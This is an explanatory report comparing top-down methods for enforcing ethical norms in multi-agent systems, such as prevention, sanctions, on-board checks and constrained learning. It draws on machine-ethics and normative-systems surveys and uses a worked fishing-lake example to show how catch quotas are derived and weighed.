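# Top-down enforcement of ethical behaviour in multi-agent systems: the main approaches and how they compare

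## Agents, norms and the two meanings of "top-down"

A multi-agent system is a set of software agents or robots that act in the same environment, where the result depends on what all of them do. Examples include trading programs on an electricity market and delivery robots that share a pavement. The agents often work for different owners with conflicting interests, so whoever runs the environment usually wants some rules about false bids, blocked pavements or fair shares. Top-down enforcement means holding the agents to rules that a designer or authority has fixed in advance. The methods include software that refuses forbidden actions, fines after the event, rules in an agent's own code, and limits on what a learning agent may try.

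### Agents, systems and norms

*Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025) defines an agent roughly as a program or machine that perceives its surroundings and acts on them over a period of time, in pursuit of goals, without step-by-step instruction. Its examples range from a heating controller to software that drives a car. Most agents act for a person or an organisation. *New Foundations of Ethical Multiagent Systems* (Murukannaiah, Ajmeri and colleagues, 2020) calls that party the principal if it makes decisions in the system, and uses "stakeholder" for anyone with an interest in how the system works. When a hospital transfers a patient, the nurse and the physician are principals, while the patient is usually only a stakeholder. Norms often exist to protect people in the patient's position, who have no agent acting for them.

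In a closed system, one designer builds all the agents, or can at least inspect and alter them. A warehouse with robots from a single supplier is closed. An open system, such as an online marketplace, lets agents built by strangers join and leave, and its designer can see only their behaviour. This difference matters later in the report because designers cannot write rules into agents whose code they cannot change.

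*Norm emergence in multiagent systems* (Morris-Martin, De Vos and Padget, 2019) distinguishes two senses of "norm" in the research literature, a rule of expected behaviour and behaviour that is common in a society. Enforcement needs the first sense, so a norm here is an explicit rule that obliges, forbids or permits an action for some role under some condition, often with a stated consequence for breach. An obligation requires the action ("report your catch"), and a prohibition rules it out ("do not fish at night"). A permission leaves the agent free to act or not, and can serve as an exception to a prohibition.

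An authority is whoever may set the norms and respond to breaches, such as a regulator, a platform operator or a committee of owners. It also has rules of its own to follow. In *Governing Governance*, a doctoral thesis on formal models of rule-making, King (2016) distinguishes two kinds of these rules. Some constrain what an authority's rules should contain, as a human rights charter constrains national law. A law that ignores the charter is a bad law, but it is still a law. Other rules determine how and when an authority can change its rules. For example, a government can legislate only through its existing procedures, so if it skips them, it has not made a law.

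### Four agents and a lake

Suppose four agents fish the same lake in rounds, each for a different owner. The stock recovers after a round if the total catch is at most 40 tonnes, so the lake authority has set a norm that allows each agent 10 tonnes a round. A tonne is worth 1 credit.

If all four agents comply, the catch is 40 tonnes, each owner earns 10 credits and the stock recovers. If one agent takes 20 tonnes instead, its owner earns 20 credits, a gain of 10. But the total catch is then 50 tonnes and the stock does not recover, which is a loss for all four owners.

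One of the agents supplies a hospital and sometimes has good reason to take 15 tonnes. If the other three take 10 each, the total is 45, which is too much for the lake. The hospital can have its extra fish without harm to the lake only if the other three take no more than 25 tonnes between them, so somebody has to decide which of them will catch less.

Not every norm creates this temptation. *Learning Fair Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games with Indirect Reciprocity* (2024) adopts a distinction from earlier work between "conventional" norms, which solve coordination problems, and "essential" norms, which solve cooperation problems. A rule that boats pass each other on the right is conventional, since nobody gains by steering left once most boats follow it. The catch limit is essential. Within a single round, an agent that takes 20 tonnes earns 10 credits more than one that complies, whatever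 the other three do. The limit therefore needs enforcement, while the passing rule mostly does not.

### Top-down ethics and top-down authority

Two research communities use the label "top-down", and they mean different things by it.

In machine ethics, the field that tries to build moral decision-making into computers and robots, "top-down" describes where an agent's ethics comes from. The usage goes back to *Artificial Morality* (2005), in which Allen, Smit and Wallach sorted strategies into top-down, bottom-up and hybrid. *Implementations in Machine Ethics* (2020), a survey, calls this the field's most influential scheme. A top-down designer turns a stated principle, such as Kant's categorical imperative, into a procedure. *Why Machine Ethics?* (2006), by the same three researchers, describes this as encoding an ethical theory in software and using it to rank the agent's options by moral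 acceptability. A bottom-up designer lets the agent learn from examples or from a signal of success and failure. Delphi, the system described in *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (2021), learned from the moral judgements of ordinary people. Hybrids combine the two approaches. In one version mentioned in *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)* (2024), the agent learns how good or bad various outcomes are and then applies a fixed theory to what it has learned.

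A practical advantage of explicit principles is that people can read them and check a program against them. *Specifying Agent Ethics* points out that top-down systems are generally easier to verify, because computer scientists have long experience of proving things about programs that manipulate symbols. The usual complaint is that explicit principles are rigid. In *Adaptive Reinforcement Learning of Multi-Agent Ethically-Aligned Behaviours*, Chaput, Boissier and Guillermin (2023) object that a fixed set of rules cannot adapt to new situations or to changes in society's views. They also note a problem with learning from people, whose recorded behaviour includes speeding and acts of spite.

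In multi-agent research, "top-down" refers to who makes the rule. Morris-Martin and colleagues contrast norms that come from an authority with norms that come from the populace. Other authors call the two approaches "legalist", where designers work out the norms beforehand and a central authority imposes them, and "interactionist", where norms arise from repeated interactions among the agents. *Prosocial Norm Emergence in Multiagent Systems* (2020) proposes an interactionist framework and requires that no central authority force the agents to adopt anything.

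There is a serious case for emergence, but it offers weak guarantees for a problem like the lake. In its favour, Morris-Martin and colleagues report the argument that central policing takes a lot of resources, and they add that norms fixed at design time cause trouble when circumstances change, because someone must then redesign all the agents. However, most of the studies they review count a norm as established once 90% of agents follow it. If the lake is scaled up to 100 agents and 1,000 tonnes, and 90 agents take 10 tonnes while the other 10 take 20, the norm has emerged by that standard, but the catch is 1,100 tonnes. The norm that emerges may also be a bad one. Morris-Martin and colleagues mention extortion rackets, an established norm in some places under Mafia control. On the lake, taking 15 tonnes each could become the custom just as easily as taking 10.

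A system can be top-down in one sense but not the other. Chaput and colleagues describe Ethicaa, a design by Cointe, Bonnet and Boissier that gives each agent explicit moral values and several ethical principles ranked by priority. The agent discards the actions that its top principle rejects, then repeats this with the next principle until one action remains. It also judges other agents by its own values. This is top-down in the machine-ethics sense, but the design does not depend on an authority with one set of rules for all agents. Two agents with different priorities may each act correctly by their own standards and still condemn each other.

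GenEth, a system by Anderson, Anderson and Berenz, can illustrate the opposite case. It learns a logical formula from ethicists' decisions in a range of situations, then uses the formula to select an agent's actions. This is bottom-up machine ethics, and GenEth considers only one agent. If the lake authority required every boat to run the learned formula, it would be imposing from above a rule that nobody had derived from a stated principle.

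The rest of this report covers systems that are top-down in both senses, where an authority sets the rules and states them explicitly on ethical grounds instead of deriving them from examples. The catch limit qualifies because it follows from two stated principles, that the lake must be able to recover and that the owners should have equal shares. The agents may still learn under this definition. *Learning Fair Cooperation*, for example, imposes the norms and lets the agents' strategies evolve under them.

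### Why ethical agents are not enough

An authority still needs norms even if every designer builds an ethical agent. In the lake example, each agent might follow the principle "never take more than the lake can bear". An agent that plans to take 12 tonnes can reason, correctly, that this is far below 40 and that the lake will recover if the others take about 9 each. If all four reason this way, the total catch is 48. No agent is greedy or careless about the lake, but the principle doesn't divide the total among them. The norm does, by turning a limit on the joint catch, which no agent controls, into a limit on each agent's own catch, which it can control.

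Darius and colleagues argue that good behaviour by the parts of a system does not always produce good behaviour by the whole. They describe an imagined electricity grid in which software agents trade and balance power. In one failure, the agents imitate each other until too many do the same thing at once (herding). In another, they coordinate without communicating, in a way that harms everyone else (tacit collusion). The scenarios are built from earlier literature, so they illustrate how such harm could arise but are little evidence of how often it would. Overuse of a shared resource has at least some experimental precedent. Darius and colleagues cite work by Piatti and colleagues on a population of AI agents, in which failure to establish sustainable norms could lead to the destruction of the resource.

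A second difficulty, raised by Chaput and colleagues, is that even if someone built an agent guaranteed to behave ethically, it would have to work alongside others that may have different ethical preferences or none. If one agent takes only 10 tonnes of fish while its three neighbours take 20 each, the total catch is still 70 tonnes, and its restraint does very little to protect the fish.

No single agent can determine what the system as a whole should aim at. *Prosocial Norm Emergence* uses the term micro ethics for the conduct of one agent and macro ethics for the system. Murukannaiah and colleagues complain that research on AI ethics has focused on individual machines in hypothetical dilemmas and largely left out the society around them. They propose that designers explicitly choose an ethical stance for the system. An egalitarian stance minimises disparities in how well stakeholders'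 preferences are satisfied, while a utilitarian one maximises total welfare whatever the disparities. The choice affects the catch limit. Ten tonnes each would not be egalitarian in this sense if the hospital needs more fish than the others, because equal tonnage would leave it worse served. A utilitarian authority might well assign 15 tonnes to the hospital and divide 25 among the rest.

### Obeying a norm and acting ethically

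Successful enforcement produces compliance, which is not the same as ethical conduct. Murukannaiah and colleagues observe that an agent may correctly follow an unethical directive. It may also follow a directive that is well meant but harmful. If the authority has overestimated what the lake can bear, and the true limit is 30 tonnes, four obedient agents will ruin it. Conversely, the hospital's agent breaches the norm when it takes 15 tonnes, but it may be right to do so.

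Agents may also comply with a norm for different reasons. Morris-Martin and colleagues cite a classification by Criado and colleagues in which an agent may comply unconditionally, or only when compliance benefits itself, the whole society, or some agent it favours. In an ordinary round, agents using any of the four strategies may land the same 10 tonnes, but the self-interested agent takes 20 as soon as it gains by cheating. The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri, whose account of norms Darius and colleagues use, makes a related distinction between social norms and moral rules. People follow a social norm because they expect others to follow it and to disapprove of those who don't, whereas they follow a moral rule out of conviction, whatever others do. An authority that can see only the catch cannot distinguish these motives, and for most purposes it does not have to.

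The authority does have to decide how to treat well-founded breaches. *Why Machine Ethics?* distinguishes hard constraints, which an agent must never violate, from soft ones, which it may stretch to serve other goals. Philosophers draw the same distinction between absolute duties and prima facie duties, which bind unless a weightier duty overrides them. If the catch limit is hard, the hospital's agent stops at 10 tonnes and the patients get too little food. If the limit is soft, the authority must say which reasons excuse a breach and have a way to check them, because otherwise any agent could exceed the limit by claiming to supply a hospital. One approach, which Morris-Martin and colleagues attribute to Gasparini and colleagues, ranks norms by severity, so that an agent may break a minor norm now to avoid breaking a grave one later. This would allow the hospital's agent to exceed the limit,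 provided that someone has written a norm about feeding patients and ranked it above the catch limit.

### Where enforcement can act

An authority that wants to keep the catch within 40 tonnes can intervene in six places:

- the rules, where it sets the limit and decides whether the hospital gets an exception
- the environment, where a dock that accepts only 10 tonnes from each boat makes a larger landing impossible (prevention)
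- the monitor, which is the component or agent that decides from observations, such as the weight of a catch, whether an agent broke the norm
- the penalty, or sanction, which attaches a cost such as a fine or a suspension to a breach that the monitor has found
- the agent, in which a designer can install a check on every planned catch before the nets go out
- the agent's training, during which a designer can withhold forbidden catches from the options a learning agent may try

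## How surveys and frameworks divide the approaches

Approaches can be sorted by where enforcement acts, but researchers who survey machine ethics usually sort systems by the moral theory programmed into them, and those who study norms tend to sort by where a norm came from. The choice determines what a reader can learn from a survey and, to some extent, which systems it includes.

### Machine-ethics systems, sorted by moral theory

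*Implementations in Machine Ethics*, the 2020 survey by Suzanne Tolmeijer and four co-authors, covers systems that someone had built or described in enough detail to build. The researchers searched eight databases for the word "implementation" together with terms such as "machine ethics" and "roboethics". They kept 37 of the 706 hits, then followed up related work and other publications by the same first authors until nothing new qualified. The final set is 49 papers describing 48 machines. Ethical behaviour had to be a paper's main focus, and the system had to be explicitly sensitive to ethical considerations, so an autopilot designed only for safety would not count.

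The researchers classified each system by its type of ethical theory, its technology, and its non-technical features, which include whether it is top-down, bottom-up or hybrid. A deontological system checks whether an action fits its rules or duties, while a consequentialist one compares outcomes and picks the action that produces the most well-being. A system built on virtue ethics would try to act as a person of good character would. Particularism holds that no general principle covers every case, so a particularist system judges each situation on its own features and uses rules only as rough guides.

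The classification has 50 entries, because one paper describes two systems of different types. Fifteen are deontological, nine consequentialist and two particularist. None relies on virtue ethics alone. Twelve combine theories, four leave the choice of theory to whoever installs the system, and the researchers marked the remaining eight as ambiguous.

Of the survey's 50 entries, 30 are top-down, 13 hybrid and 7 bottom-up. The boundaries between these categories are not sharp. A health-care system by Pontier and Hoorn appears as hybrid in the survey's table and as top-down in its appendix. GenEth, which learns its formula from ethicists' decisions, counts as hybrid, presumably because it works with explicit duties as well as examples. The 60% share for top-down systems is also weak evidence of their share in multi-agent research generally, since the researchers excluded simulations in which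 ethics emerges among agents without any validation.

The type of moral theory is not very informative for someone who has to enforce a rule. Suppose two designers each program their boat to take no more than 10 tonnes. One is a deontologist, who does it because exceeding a fair share is wrong. The other is a rule utilitarian, who favours whichever rules maximise well-being and does it because everyone is better off in the long run if all boats keep to the limit. The lake authority would see each boat land 10 tonnes. *Implementations in Machine Ethics* acknowledges that systems of these two kinds can look very similar in operation.

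### The few multi-agent systems in the survey

The survey lists only four entries under multi-agent systems. One is Ethicaa, in which each agent has its own ranked principles. The other three also put the moral reasoning inside the agents, and they differ mainly in what happens when rules conflict.

Suppose the hospital's boat has a norm against taking more than 10 tonnes of fish and another that requires it to deliver 15. In the system by Wiegel and van den Berg, an agent does nothing if no available action satisfies its moral constraints, so the boat would stay in harbour and the patients would get no fish. Neto and colleagues have the agent follow whichever norm contributes most to its own desires and intentions. The hospital's boat would take 15 tonnes, but a greedy agent could use the same procedure to settle every conflict in its own favour. Mermet and Simon add a second layer of rules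 that decides between the first-layer rules when they clash. The outcome is predictable as long as someone has written a second-layer rule for the case.

None of the four, as *Implementations in Machine Ethics* describes them, has an outside authority that checks what the agents do. This is probably because the survey's search terms include "robot ethics" and "artificial moral agents" but not "norm" or "institution", the terms used in much of the research on outside enforcement. The survey describes machine ethics as several clusters of scholars who communicate little with each other, including one that works on multi-agent norms and another that works on learning.

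There is little evidence that the surveyed systems work. Over half of the papers contain no evaluation or only an informal one, such as a few example scenarios. The rest are split about evenly between tests and formal proofs. Among the multi-agent entries, Mermet and Simon gave a proof, Wiegel and van den Berg and the Ethicaa team gave example scenarios, and the researchers found no evaluation by Neto and colleagues. Even a proof shows only that a system meets its specification, which may be wrong.

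The researchers found no benchmarks for testing systems and few datasets for building them. Authors rarely published their code. These findings describe the field in 2020, and much of the later work concerns agents that learn.

### Learning agents

Only about a tenth of the papers in the 2020 survey relied purely on learning. In *Reinforcement Learning and Machine ethics*, Vishwanath, Dennis and Slavkovik (2024) reviewed work on reinforcement learning, which that survey had largely missed. In reinforcement learning, an agent tries actions, receives numerical rewards or penalties, and gradually settles on a policy, a way of choosing actions that earns as much reward as possible. They searched seven databases for papers published before 4 January 2024 and got 605 hits. They report keeping 62 papers in their introduction but 48 in their account of the selection, and do not explain the difference,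 so the raw counts in their tables are safer to use than percentages.

Changing the reward is by far the most common method, with 22 papers in the tables, compared with eight that modify the policy and a handful that alter some other component. In the lake example, changing the reward could mean subtracting points for each tonne over 10. When the papers are sorted by type of learning, 14 use ordinary reinforcement learning and 13 use a version with several objectives, where ethical behaviour has its own reward alongside profit or efficiency. Seven use inverse reinforcement learning, where the agent infers a reward from an expert's demonstrations. Only three use constrained or safe reinforcement learning, where the agent must avoid forbidden states or policies. That category is the nearest match for a norm fixed in advance, so the review covers top-down enforcement less than its size suggests.

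Unlike a constraint, a reward can be outweighed by what an agent gains from breaking a rule. If the lake's designer offers an agent a 5-credit bonus for staying within the limit, the agent will learn to exceed it, because the extra 10 tonnes are worth 10 credits.

Vishwanath and colleagues also sorted the papers by ethical theory, but these categories are weaker than those in the earlier survey. They list 13 papers under the values of human experts, 12 under deontology, 11 under consequentialism and four under virtue ethics, with five unspecified. Most papers did not state an ethical position, so the reviewers treated a paper as deontological if it encoded rules or norms, and as consequentialist if it didn't mention any. The consequentialist count may therefore partly reflect how many papers left their ethical position unstated. The reviewers also warn against "anecdotal ethics", meaning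 methods based on the developers' own moral judgements.

The review has no separate category for multi-agent learning, although such systems appear throughout. The closest is a group of seven papers on sharing resources, the only family of test problems that had seen significant use. Some use a simple grid where agents forage and can share or steal food, and one is about distributing water among several communities. Researchers typically measured whether the community could support all its members, which would be a sensible measure for the lake too.

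### Norms sorted by where they come from

The norms literature focuses less on moral theory than on the history of a rule. In Villata's special issue *Normative Multi-Agent Systems* (2018), Frantz and Pigozzi review four models of a norm's "life cycle". The political scientists Finnemore and Sikkink proposed the earliest in 1998 to explain how norms spread between states. In their model, campaigners first persuade others to adopt a norm. Once enough states have adopted it (around a third, according to empirical studies), adoption quickly accelerates. In the last stage, people follow the norm without thinking about it.

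Later models adapt the idea to software agents. A 2011 version has ten processes, including creation, transmission, recognition, enforcement, acceptance, modification and forgetting. It allows for both norms that an authority creates and norms that emerge from interaction.

The life cycle is useful because it covers the lake authority's work after it has written the limit. The authority must tell new agents about the rule. If the lake turns out to bear only 30 tonnes, it must also replace the limit of 10 tonnes with 7.5 and make sure that no agent still follows the old one. The cycle is less useful for choosing an enforcement method. Its enforcement stage consists of recognising a breach and then applying a sanction, so a dock that makes the breach impossible has no obvious place in it.

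Darius and colleagues use a simpler scheme, based only on who made the norm. Their "prescriptive" and "emergent" categories are what other authors call the legalist and interactionist approaches. They add a third category, hybrid systems, which start with prescribed norms and let the agents develop them further. For instance, the lake authority could start with allowances of 10 tonnes each and let the agents trade them, so that the hospital's boat could get its extra fish from the others.

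The 2019 review by Morris-Martin and colleagues concentrates on the emergent approach. Darius and colleagues find this approach attractive for open or fast-changing systems, where writing the rules in advance may be infeasible. They also describe how it could go wrong in a welfare system. One agency's software might label an applicant "high risk", and software at other agencies might then adopt the label and treat it as confirmation of its own assessment. This would produce a ranking of citizens that no legislature approved. The scenario is speculative but draws on the history of SyRI, a Dutch system for detecting welfare fraud.

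Prescribed and emergent norms are harder to separate in practice than their names suggest. Darius and colleagues list four ways norms spread through a population, taken from a review by Cordova and colleagues: an adviser, role models, learning from interactions, and rewards or punishments. The adviser collects feedback from the agents, adjusts a group rule and broadcasts it to them, much as a lake authority does. Agents often punish each other under emergent norms too, so punishment does not distinguish the two kinds.

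The surveys also use "hybrid" in several senses. In *Implementations in Machine Ethics* (2020), it can mean a mixture of moral theories or of stated principles and learning. Darius and colleagues later use it to mean a mixture of prescribed and emergent norms. A boat that learns to obey a fixed limit could therefore be hybrid in the 2020 survey but purely prescriptive in Darius and colleagues' scheme.

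### Sorting by place of enforcement

In the first article of Villata's issue, Alechina, Dastani and Logan divide methods by how the system makes norms effective. The system can prevent breaches, which they call regimentation, or let them happen and respond with sanctions. Prevention can work inside an agent, so that its decision-making never selects a forbidden action, or outside it, where the system ignores the action or undoes its effects. They note that prevention greatly reduces the agents' autonomy, while sanctions preserve it but require the system to detect breaches.

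The table applies all three classifications to the same 10-tonne limit. In each version the authority sets the limit and states it as a rule, and only the means of enforcement changes.

| Classification | Main categories | Dock refuses fish over 10 tonnes | Authority fines catches over 10 tonnes | Program on each boat blocks catches over 10 tonnes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By ethical theory | Deontological, consequentialist, virtue-based, particularist, mixed | Deontological in form | Deontological in form | Deontological in form |
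| By source of the norm | Prescriptive, emergent, hybrid | Prescriptive | Prescriptive | Prescriptive |
| By place of enforcement | Prevention inside the agent, prevention outside it, sanction after a breach | Prevention outside the agent | Sanction after a breach | Prevention inside the agent |

Only the last row distinguishes the three versions. The same happens with Ronald Arkin's well-known architecture for armed robots. *Implementations in Machine Ethics* classes it as a mixture of theories in which deontology dominates. Its rules come from the laws of war and the US Army's rules of engagement, so they are prescriptive by source. Neither label indicates that a component inside the robot, the Ethical Governor, suppresses lethal actions that the rules forbid. A robot without this component, whose operators faced punishment after an unlawful attack, could have the same two labels.

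### What the surveys do not compare

None of these surveys settles which family of methods works best. The 2020 survey compares features, such as whether a system explains its decisions, and the life-cycle models compare accounts of how norms develop. Vishwanath and colleagues report that experimenters generally tested their learning agents against baselines without ethics, and seldom against another ethical method. Beating such a baseline shows that a method has some effect, but not that it works better than an alternative such as a fine.

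Formal verification does not fill the gap by itself. In Villata's issue, Alechina, Dastani and Logan treat checking whether enforcing a given set of norms guarantees a desired property of the whole system as a central problem. On the lake, verification could check whether a particular schedule of fines keeps the total catch within 40 tonnes. A positive result would be valuable, but it would apply only to that schedule and that model of the agents. It would not show whether a dock could do the same job more cheaply.

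A direct comparison would run the same four agents on the same lake under the dock, the fine and the on-board program in turn. It would record the total catch, whether the hospital got its 15 tonnes when it needed them, and what each arrangement cost to run. It would also have to include agents that look for ways round the rule, since a method that works with honest agents may fail with these.

Without such comparisons, the best reason to order the approaches by where enforcement happens is that the place determines what a designer needs access to. If strangers own the boats, the authority cannot install a program on them, whatever moral theory the program follows, but it may still control the dock. Methods that act in the same place also tend to fail in similar ways. Prevention at the dock fails if boats can land fish elsewhere, fines fail if nobody weighs the catch, and the on-board program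 fails if an owner removes it.

The three-way division is a little too coarse for this purpose. A fine depends on a monitor, which can be wrong even when the fine is the right size, so detection and punishment need separate treatment. Agents that learn also need their own category, because a rule may have to hold while they are still exploring, before there is settled behaviour to check. All of these methods need a norm precise enough to enforce, so writing the norm comes first.

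## Turning an ethical principle into an enforceable norm

The lake authority needs only one line of arithmetic to derive its catch limit from its two principles, recovery of the stock and equal shares. Most norms take more work. Someone has to find out who has a stake in the system and what they care about, decide how to weigh their interests, write the result as a norm that a monitor can apply, and check it. They will probably have to revise it later, because the first version is seldom right.

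### Whose values count

Murukannaiah and colleagues describe these steps for a sociotechnical system, which consists of people, organisations and the software that acts for them. A designer identifies the stakeholders, finds out their goals and value preferences, and writes a specification with a technical and a social part. The technical part lists what participants are able to do, and the social part lists their roles, the norms between them and the consequences of their actions. In the lake example, the boats and the scales at the dock belong to the technical part, and the catch limit belongs to the social part.

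Finding out what people value is difficult. Murukannaiah and colleagues think asking people directly is likely to be futile, and cite work by Bostyn and colleagues in which answers to hypothetical moral dilemmas did not predict what participants did in real life. They prefer to infer values from what people do, whether they approve of their agents' actions, and the sanctions others apply. Preferences also depend on context. In one of their examples, a visually impaired traveller puts safety above privacy, so his agent photographs his surroundings and sends the pictures to friends. When a trusted friend travels with him, he does not need to give up any privacy. An authority that recorded only that he prefers safety would write the wrong norm for journeys with the friend.

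However, observation works poorly for stakeholders who make no decisions in the system. The hospital's patients never fish, so an authority that learned values only from behaviour on the lake would learn nothing about the patients' values.

Once the authority knows the values, it has to weigh them. Murukannaiah and colleagues call a way of doing this an "ethical posture". An individual posture is how one agent responds to the preferences of the people its actions affect, and a systemic posture is how the system's designers respond to the preferences of its stakeholders. The two can differ. For example, an owner who cares only about profit may fish a lake managed by an egalitarian authority. Top-down enforcement mainly needs a systemic posture, because the authority can set fishing quotas but can't control the owner's attitude.

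### One lake, three sets of quotas

The choice between a utilitarian and an egalitarian posture affects the norm when the agents differ. In an example with invented figures, one agent has a better boat and spends 0.1 credits to catch a tonne, while the other three spend 0.7. A tonne still sells for 1 credit, so the efficient agent makes a profit of 0.9 credits per tonne and each of the others makes 0.3. We leave aside the hospital's special need for now and assume the owners care only about profit. The total catch must stay within 40 tonnes.

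| Aim of the authority | Efficient agent | Each of the other three | Total profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest total profit (utilitarian) | 40 tonnes, 36 credits | 0 tonnes, 0 credits | 36 credits |
| Equal tonnage | 10 tonnes, 9 credits | 10 tonnes, 3 credits | 18 credits |
| Equal profit (egalitarian) | 4 tonnes, 3.6 credits | 12 tonnes, 3.6 credits | 14.4 credits |

Neither a utilitarian nor an egalitarian authority would keep the existing limit of 10 tonnes per boat. A utilitarian authority would give the whole catch to the best boat, while an egalitarian one would give that boat the smallest quota and accept less than half the total profit of the utilitarian allocation.

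Another problem with egalitarianism, in this sense of minimising disparities, is that the authority could satisfy it perfectly by closing the lake, since every owner would then make a profit of 0. Ruling this out requires another principle, such as maximin, which is to make the worst-off party as well off as possible. With quotas alone, the best outcome under maximin is the 3.6 credits each in the last row.

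Part of the conflict arises because the norms regulate only tonnage. If the efficient agent catches all 40 tonnes and its owner pays 9 credits to each of the other three, all four end up with 9 credits. This maximises total profit, eliminates disparity, and leaves nobody worse off than under equal tonnage. It fails when an owner wants fish instead of money, as the hospital does, but it is a reason to consider more than one type of norm before concluding that two values are incompatible.

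### A menu of 21 principles

There are many other ways to weigh interests. In *Macro Ethics Principles for Responsible AI Systems*, Woodgate and Ajmeri (2024) reviewed 81 papers from AI and computer science and arranged the principles they found into a tree with 21 entries. The first four rows of the table below come from the deontological and virtue branches, and the last three come from the consequentialist branch.

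| Concern | Principles | What an authority would examine |
|---|---|---|
| Duty | Deontology in general, Kantian ethics | Whether an act fits a duty, and whether everyone could act on the same reasons |
| Equality | Egalitarianism, non-maleficence, equality of opportunity, luck, autonomy | Whether shares, harms, opportunities or levels of autonomy are equal, and whether bad luck leaves anyone worse off |
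| Contribution | Proportionalism, libertarian, desert-based | What each party put in, with or without a correction for luck |
| Character | Virtue ethics | What traits the agent has |
| Total outcome | Consequentialism in general, utilitarianism, act utilitarianism, hedonic act utilitarianism, rule utilitarianism | How much good an act, or general obedience to a rule, produces |
| Individual outcomes | Maximin, envy-freeness | How the worst-off party fares, and whether anyone would prefer another's share |
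| Harm | Doctrine of double effect, do no harm, do no instrumental harm | Whether an act causes harm, and whether the harm is a means or a side effect |

Equal tonnage can also be justified by a principle, envy-freeness, which requires that no agent would rather have another agent's share. Equal tonnage meets this requirement because all the quotas are identical. Equal profits do not, since the efficient agent would much prefer one of the 12-tonne quotas to its own 4 tonnes.

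For some of the principles, the authority would need to know why the boat is efficient. A luck egalitarian would want to cancel the advantage if the owner inherited the boat, while a desert-based rule would let an owner who built it through years of effort keep at least part of the gain. Woodgate and Ajmeri point out that it is often hard to say what is genuinely within a person's control, so a norm based on either principle may be hard to apply.

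Other entries do not lead to a quota. Virtue ethics, for instance, concerns the fisher's character and does not determine how many tonnes they may catch. "Deontology" and "consequentialism" are too broad to determine a quota, although Woodgate and Ajmeri found that many papers name them without specifying a type. Woodgate and Ajmeri also left out non-Western traditions such as Confucian and Hindu ethics, which they thought would need their own taxonomies.

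An authority can combine principles. Woodgate (2025), in *Ethical Decision-Making in Multi-Agent Systems*, argues for using each principle where it works best, because every principle has counter-intuitive implications in some cases. She reports that in a simulation of berry harvesting, societies whose agents combined several principles were fairer and more sustainable than societies whose agents applied only one. This is only mild support for an authority combining principles, because the agents did the moral reasoning themselves and Woodgate describes the scenario as abstracted and says more realistic ones are needed.

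### The grammar of a norm

"Share the lake fairly" is not yet enforceable, because a monitor cannot tell from an agent's catch whether the agent has obeyed it. In 1995 the political scientists Sue Crawford and Elinor Ostrom proposed a grammar, ADICO, for writing such rules more exactly. The letters stand for attributes (who), deontic (must, must not or may), aim (the action), conditions (when and where) and "or else" (the consequence of a breach). A later version, ABDICO, adds the object that the action affects. The catch limit and the hospital's exception fit the grammar as follows.

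| Part | Catch limit | Hospital exception |
|---|---|---|
| Attributes | Every agent that fishes the lake | The agent that supplies the hospital |
| Object | Fish from the lake | Fish from the lake |
| Deontic | must not | may |
| Aim | land more than 10 tonnes | land up to 15 tonnes |
| Conditions | in any round | in a round for which the hospital has certified a shortage in advance |
| Or else | the authority fines the owner | none, because this is a permission |

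To keep the total at 40 tonnes, the exception needs a companion norm that bars each of the other three from landing more than 8⅓ tonnes in rounds with a certified shortage.

Software needs a more formal statement of the norm. Dell'Anna, Dastani and Dalpiaz (2018), in *Reasoning about Norms Revision*, write a norm as a condition, an obligation or prohibition, a deadline and a sanction. The norm comes into force when its condition becomes true, and stays in force until an agent obeys or breaches it or the deadline passes. In this notation the catch limit is roughly (round open; forbidden: landing over 10 tonnes; round closed; fine). The deadline is especially important for obligations, because without one an agent could put off reporting its catch indefinitely and never breach its duty to report.

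This notation has no separate place for the parties to a norm. *Sociotechnical Systems and Ethics in the Large* (Chopra and Singh, 2018) names two parties in most of its norms. In its example of driverless cars, a regulatory agency prohibits the owner from operating a vehicle without a certificate of roadworthiness. The owner has the duty to comply, and the agency is entitled to hold the owner to account. The paper also recommends norms that people can evaluate objectively, to avoid disputes about who broke them.

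Even "land more than 10 tonnes" leaves room for dispute. An agent that catches 15 tonnes could pass 5 to another boat before docking and claim to have landed only 10. The authority can close this gap with a definition, for example by counting fish passed to another boat as landed by the boat that caught them.

### Computing which norms serve the stated values

An authority may have dozens of candidate norms, too many to compare every combination by hand. Marc Serramia, Maite López-Sánchez, Juan Rodríguez-Aguilar and others treat the choice as an optimisation problem. *Automating decision making to help establish norm-based regulations* (2017) starts from the relations between candidates. One norm may generalise another, as a ban on night fishing covers a ban on night trawling. Two norms may also be incompatible or interchangeable. The aim is to represent as many candidates as possible at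 the lowest cost, while also considering the moral values that the norms support.

*Encoding Ethics to Compute Value-Aligned Norms* (2023) concentrates on the values. It defines a norm promotion function, which expresses whether a norm promotes or demotes a value and, where possible, by how much. The task is then to find the set of norms that is best aligned with the values. In a simple form, the quantity to maximise is

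alignment(N) = sum of w(v) × p(n, v) over every norm n in the set N and every value v,

where w(v) is the weight of the value and p(n, v) is the degree to which the norm promotes it, from −1 to +1.

Suppose the authority must choose between a plain 10-tonne limit and a package that adds the hospital exception and its companion norm, and that it scores the package as a single norm. Both options get +1 for the recovery of the stock. The plain limit gets +1 for equality and −1 for patients' health, while the package gets −1 for equality and +1 for health. If the weights are 3 for recovery, 1 for equality and 2 for health, the plain limit scores 3 + 1 − 2 = 2 and the package scores 3 − 1 + 2 = 4. The package wins under any weights that put health above equality. Optimisation software can make this comparison for far larger sets of norms, but people make the moral decision when they set the weights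 and scores.

The choice to add up utilities is also an ethical one. Woodgate and Ajmeri classify the norm selection work of Serramia, Lopez-Sanchez and colleagues, whose papers include *Moral Values in Norm Decision Making* (2018), as an application of utilitarianism because it sums the utilities of the values that a norm supports. An egalitarian authority would need a different formula, such as one that maximises the score of the least satisfied stakeholder.

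Summing over separate norms also gives the wrong result when the norms interact. The catch limit and the hospital exception each look harmless alone, but together they allow too large a catch if the companion norm is missing. *Value alignment* (Sierra, Osman and colleagues, 2021) avoids this problem by judging norms on their effects. It represents a value as a preference over states of the world. A norm is aligned with that value to the extent that the future states it leads to are preferable to what came before. *Measuring Value Alignment* (2023) builds on a similar idea to calculate how much better one norm serves a given value than another in the same world.

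Montes and Sierra use this approach to tune norms in *Value-Guided Synthesis of Parametric Normative Systems*. The designer leaves a number in the norm open and searches for the setting that best promotes the chosen values. On the lake, that number could be the limit *q*, and its best setting depends on how well the authority expects to enforce it. If all four agents comply, the highest limit that lets the stock recover is 10 tonnes. If the model includes one agent that always takes 20, the other three have only 20 tonnes to share, and *q* falls to 6⅔.

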